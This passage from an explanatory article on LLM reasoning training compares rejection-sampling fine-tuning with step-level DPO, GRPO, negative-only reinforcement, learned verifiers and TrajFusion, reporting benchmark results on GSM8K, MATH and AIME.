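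Training on the model's own answers worked as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the stronger models. Part of this advantage came from having several answers per problem. But even with one answer per problem, accuracy was more than one percentage point higher with the model's own answers than with the stronger models' answers.

The researchers attribute this to a model learning its own answers more easily. The pre-trained model already gave them a higher probability, so fine-tuning relied less on memorizing unfamiliar text. However, the model had learned from the stronger models' solutions before it wrote any, so its own answers were not independent of theirs.

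The doubling also reduces errors only modestly. With more problems from the stronger models, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Doubling D therefore cuts the error rate by about 10% of its previous level on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

Adding correct answers to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping. Setlur and colleagues kept the set at 8,000 or 16,000 problems and increased the self-generated answers from 10,000 to 50,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell.

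They blame spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in a solution that still reaches the right answer. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives more from her family. The model wrongly calculates that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, but doesn't use this number and correctly finds that she still needs $5. A model that has learned to write such steps might get the answer wrong on another problem.

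To test this explanation, the researchers inserted steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that ended correctly. The model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the one that had generated the solutions. This shows that spurious steps can do harm, but not that the number occurring naturally in the data caused the drop on GSM8K.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Setlur and colleagues used wrong answers to identify such steps. Let Q be the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in a solution. The advantage of a step is

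A = Q after the step − Q before the step.

If continuations started just before a step succeed 60% of the time and those started just after it succeed 10% of the time, the step has an advantage of −0.5. Checking only the final answer would give every step in the solution the same label.

Their main method works as follows.

1. Draw eight wrong solutions for each problem.
2. After each step, sample several continuations to estimate Q. The researchers counted a success if the best of five continuations would be correct, which makes the estimate less noisy.
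3. Find the first step at which Q is lowest, and cut the wrong solution off there.
4. Pair the shortened solution with a correct one, and train with DPO to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one.

This gave the same accuracy as training on eight times as many problems and solutions from the stronger models. By the formulas above, eight times as much data would cut the error rate by 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure doesn't account for the extra compute. For example, eight wrong solutions per problem, with five steps each and five continuations per step, would require 200 extra continuations per problem.

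Ordinary DPO, which contrasts a complete correct solution with a complete wrong one, did not improve on the fine-tuned model. It makes every step of the wrong solution less likely, including the sound ones, and rewards any spurious steps in the correct solution. Extending the step-level method to also find spurious steps in correct solutions further reduced errors on MATH.

Whether wrong answers help also depends on the starting model. In a small path-finding task, they helped when the model had trained briefly or stopped at its best validation score. They made no difference after it had trained for too long, because its memorized solutions no longer showed which step was unreliable.

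Later work supports the general idea but doesn't test the eightfold figure on current models. As described in the previous section, Slinko and colleagues improved on ordinary RFT by excluding bad steps from the loss. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random mistakes, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

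### How close does RFT come to reinforcement learning?

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with several reinforcement learning methods. For RAFT and GRPO, they drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. RAFT trained the model on the correct answers and discarded the rest, then drew new answers from the updated model.

They also tested RAFT++, which still uses only correct answers but limits how far each batch can move the model. It compares a token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling:

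s = π(token) / π_old(token).

Once s rises above a set limit, the token no longer contributes to the update. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterated DPO | Correct and wrong | 48.8 | Not reported |
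| Reinforce | Correct and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Correct and wrong | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Correct and wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Correct and wrong, from partly solved problems | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT++ scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT and 0.2 points lower than GRPO. Limiting repeated updates on the same answers therefore helped much more than adding wrong answers did. Weighting tokens by s without the limit gave worse results than RAFT, so the gain over RAFT depended on the limit.

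RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and finished slightly behind. Its entropy also fell faster, which suggests it ran out of varied attempts to learn from. On the Llama model, raising the upper limit on s kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training, so some of the variety that wrong answers help preserve can be kept without them. The study reports average accuracy but not pass@k, so its results don't show whether the RAFT++ model solved a narrower range of problems.

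Wrong answers did harm when they came from problems where all the model's answers were wrong. Basic Reinforce gives a reward of +1 to correct answers and −1 to wrong ones, and leaving out these problems improved it more than any other single change the researchers tested. GRPO ignores them because it compares each reward with the average for the same problem, and here every reward equals the average. RFT drops them too.

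GRPO also weights problems differently from RAFT, so the comparison changes more than the use of wrong answers.

### What a penalty can do that discarding can't

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two halves of reinforcement learning separately. One version only rewarded correct answers, much like RAFT, and the other only penalized wrong ones. Both sampled eight answers to each problem in the MATH training set, always from the latest model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

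| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with a weight of 0.1 on correct answers | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Training on correct answers alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and on MATH the model scored lower than the base model with as few as four samples. The AIME differences are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems.

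Entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on correct answers, but stayed near its original level when it trained only on wrong ones. GRPO and PPO were in between.

To see how this happens, suppose the next word in a solution has three options. The model picks the first 60% of the time, and it leads to a wrong answer. It picks the other two 30% and 10% of the time, and both lead to right answers. The table shows how one sample changes each word's score, leaving out the learning rate.

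| Update | Wrong word (60%) | Common right word (30%) | Rare right word (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a sample with the common right word | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Penalize a sample with the wrong word | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Discard a sample with the wrong word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the common right word also makes the rare one less likely, although both work. Penalizing the wrong word raises the probability of both right words, in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model already has good alternatives, the penalty can make them more likely without the model first sampling them. But it would raise the probability of bad alternatives in the same way.

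Averaged over all possible answers, rewards and penalties have the same effect. Rewarding correct answers raises the success rate p, penalizing wrong ones lowers 1 − p, and

−∇(1 − p) = ∇p.

The difference comes from training on a limited number of samples. If the model always solves a problem, rewarding its answers produces an average update of zero, but the updates from individual samples can still make some solutions disappear by chance. Training with penalties alone produces no updates on that problem.

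The reverse holds for very hard problems, where penalties are the noisier signal because the model produces many wrong samples and gets little indication of what to do instead. This may explain why Xiong and colleagues found penalties harmful on problems with no correct answers, while Zhu and colleagues got good results from penalties alone. Xiong and colleagues saw the harm in a Llama model that started at 13.1% on its benchmarks, whereas Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already solved 63.2% of MATH problems.

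Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. Penalizing wrong answers alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with thinking switched on. Training on correct answers alone did not improve the model. It reinforced the model's usual way of answering and did not bring out its better reasoning.

A developer can't simply add wrong answers to an RFT dataset and reverse the sign of their loss. The reversed loss is log π(y), which falls without limit as the answer becomes less likely, so a fixed set of wrong answers could push the model arbitrarily far. Reinforcement learning reduces this risk by drawing new samples and limiting each update.

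### Learned verifiers and written corrections

Wrong answers can also help train a second model to recognize mistakes. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on correct solutions, as in RFT, and trained another with DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. At test time, the first model generates many solutions and the second selects the one it scores highest, without access to the correct answer.

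They ran three rounds with 16 samples per problem, using LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models. Accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in programming than with earlier self-training and verification methods. Some of these comparisons were between the best of 64 solutions and a single attempt, so the gains partly reflect extra compute at test time. With equal numbers of samples on GSM8K, the learned verifier still beat a majority vote, although its lead shrank slightly beyond 64 samples.

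The researchers needed separate models for writing solutions and choosing among them. When they used the verifier for both, the accuracy of its own solutions began to fall after a few training updates, even as it became better at choosing.

Another option is to keep wrong attempts in the training text and show how to recover from them. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, call this TrajFusion. Each training example contains one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a fixed sentence of reflection, and ends with a correct solution. The number of wrong attempts is

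min(k_max, ⌊α · r · u⌋),

where r is the share of wrong samples, u is the number of different wrong answers, and α and k_max are settings. A problem with no wrong samples gives an ordinary RFT example.

All the solutions came from a teacher model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so this is filtered distillation. With 100,000 examples, TrajFusion raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 38.8% to 41.3% for LLaMA3-8B and from 50.2% to 52.3% for DeepSeekMath-7B, compared with training on the same correct solutions alone. But the TrajFusion examples were longer, so the models also trained on more text. A comparison with examples that each contain several correct solutions would show how much the mistakes contributed.

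A test with LLaMA3-8B gives better evidence that the content of the mistakes matters. The model scored 43.2% on MATH when trained on attempts with different wrong answers, compared with 40.7% when trained on attempts with the most common wrong answer. The average number of wrong attempts was the same in both cases. The model trained on varied mistakes also wrote shorter responses, so longer reasoning can't explain its higher score.

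### Evidence about selection rules

Most of these experiments keep the selection rule fixed and change the training method, so they can't show which correct answers to keep. Yin and colleagues kept one correct answer at random, while Xiong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained on all of them. A comparison of selection rules should control how hard the model trains on each answer, because RAFT and RAFT++ used the same rule and still finished 3.8 points apart on the Qwen model. That gap is large enough to hide a moderate difference between two rules.

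Hosseini and colleagues tested a different rule for choosing among correct answers. In each of three rounds on the MBPP programming tasks, they drew 64 programs per task and kept the eight correct ones that their learned verifier scored highest. The final model solved 46.3% of the tasks in one attempt and 53.2% when the verifier chose one of 64 attempts. They judged that this brought no substantial gain over keeping correct programs without ranking them, but they tried it only on MBPP.
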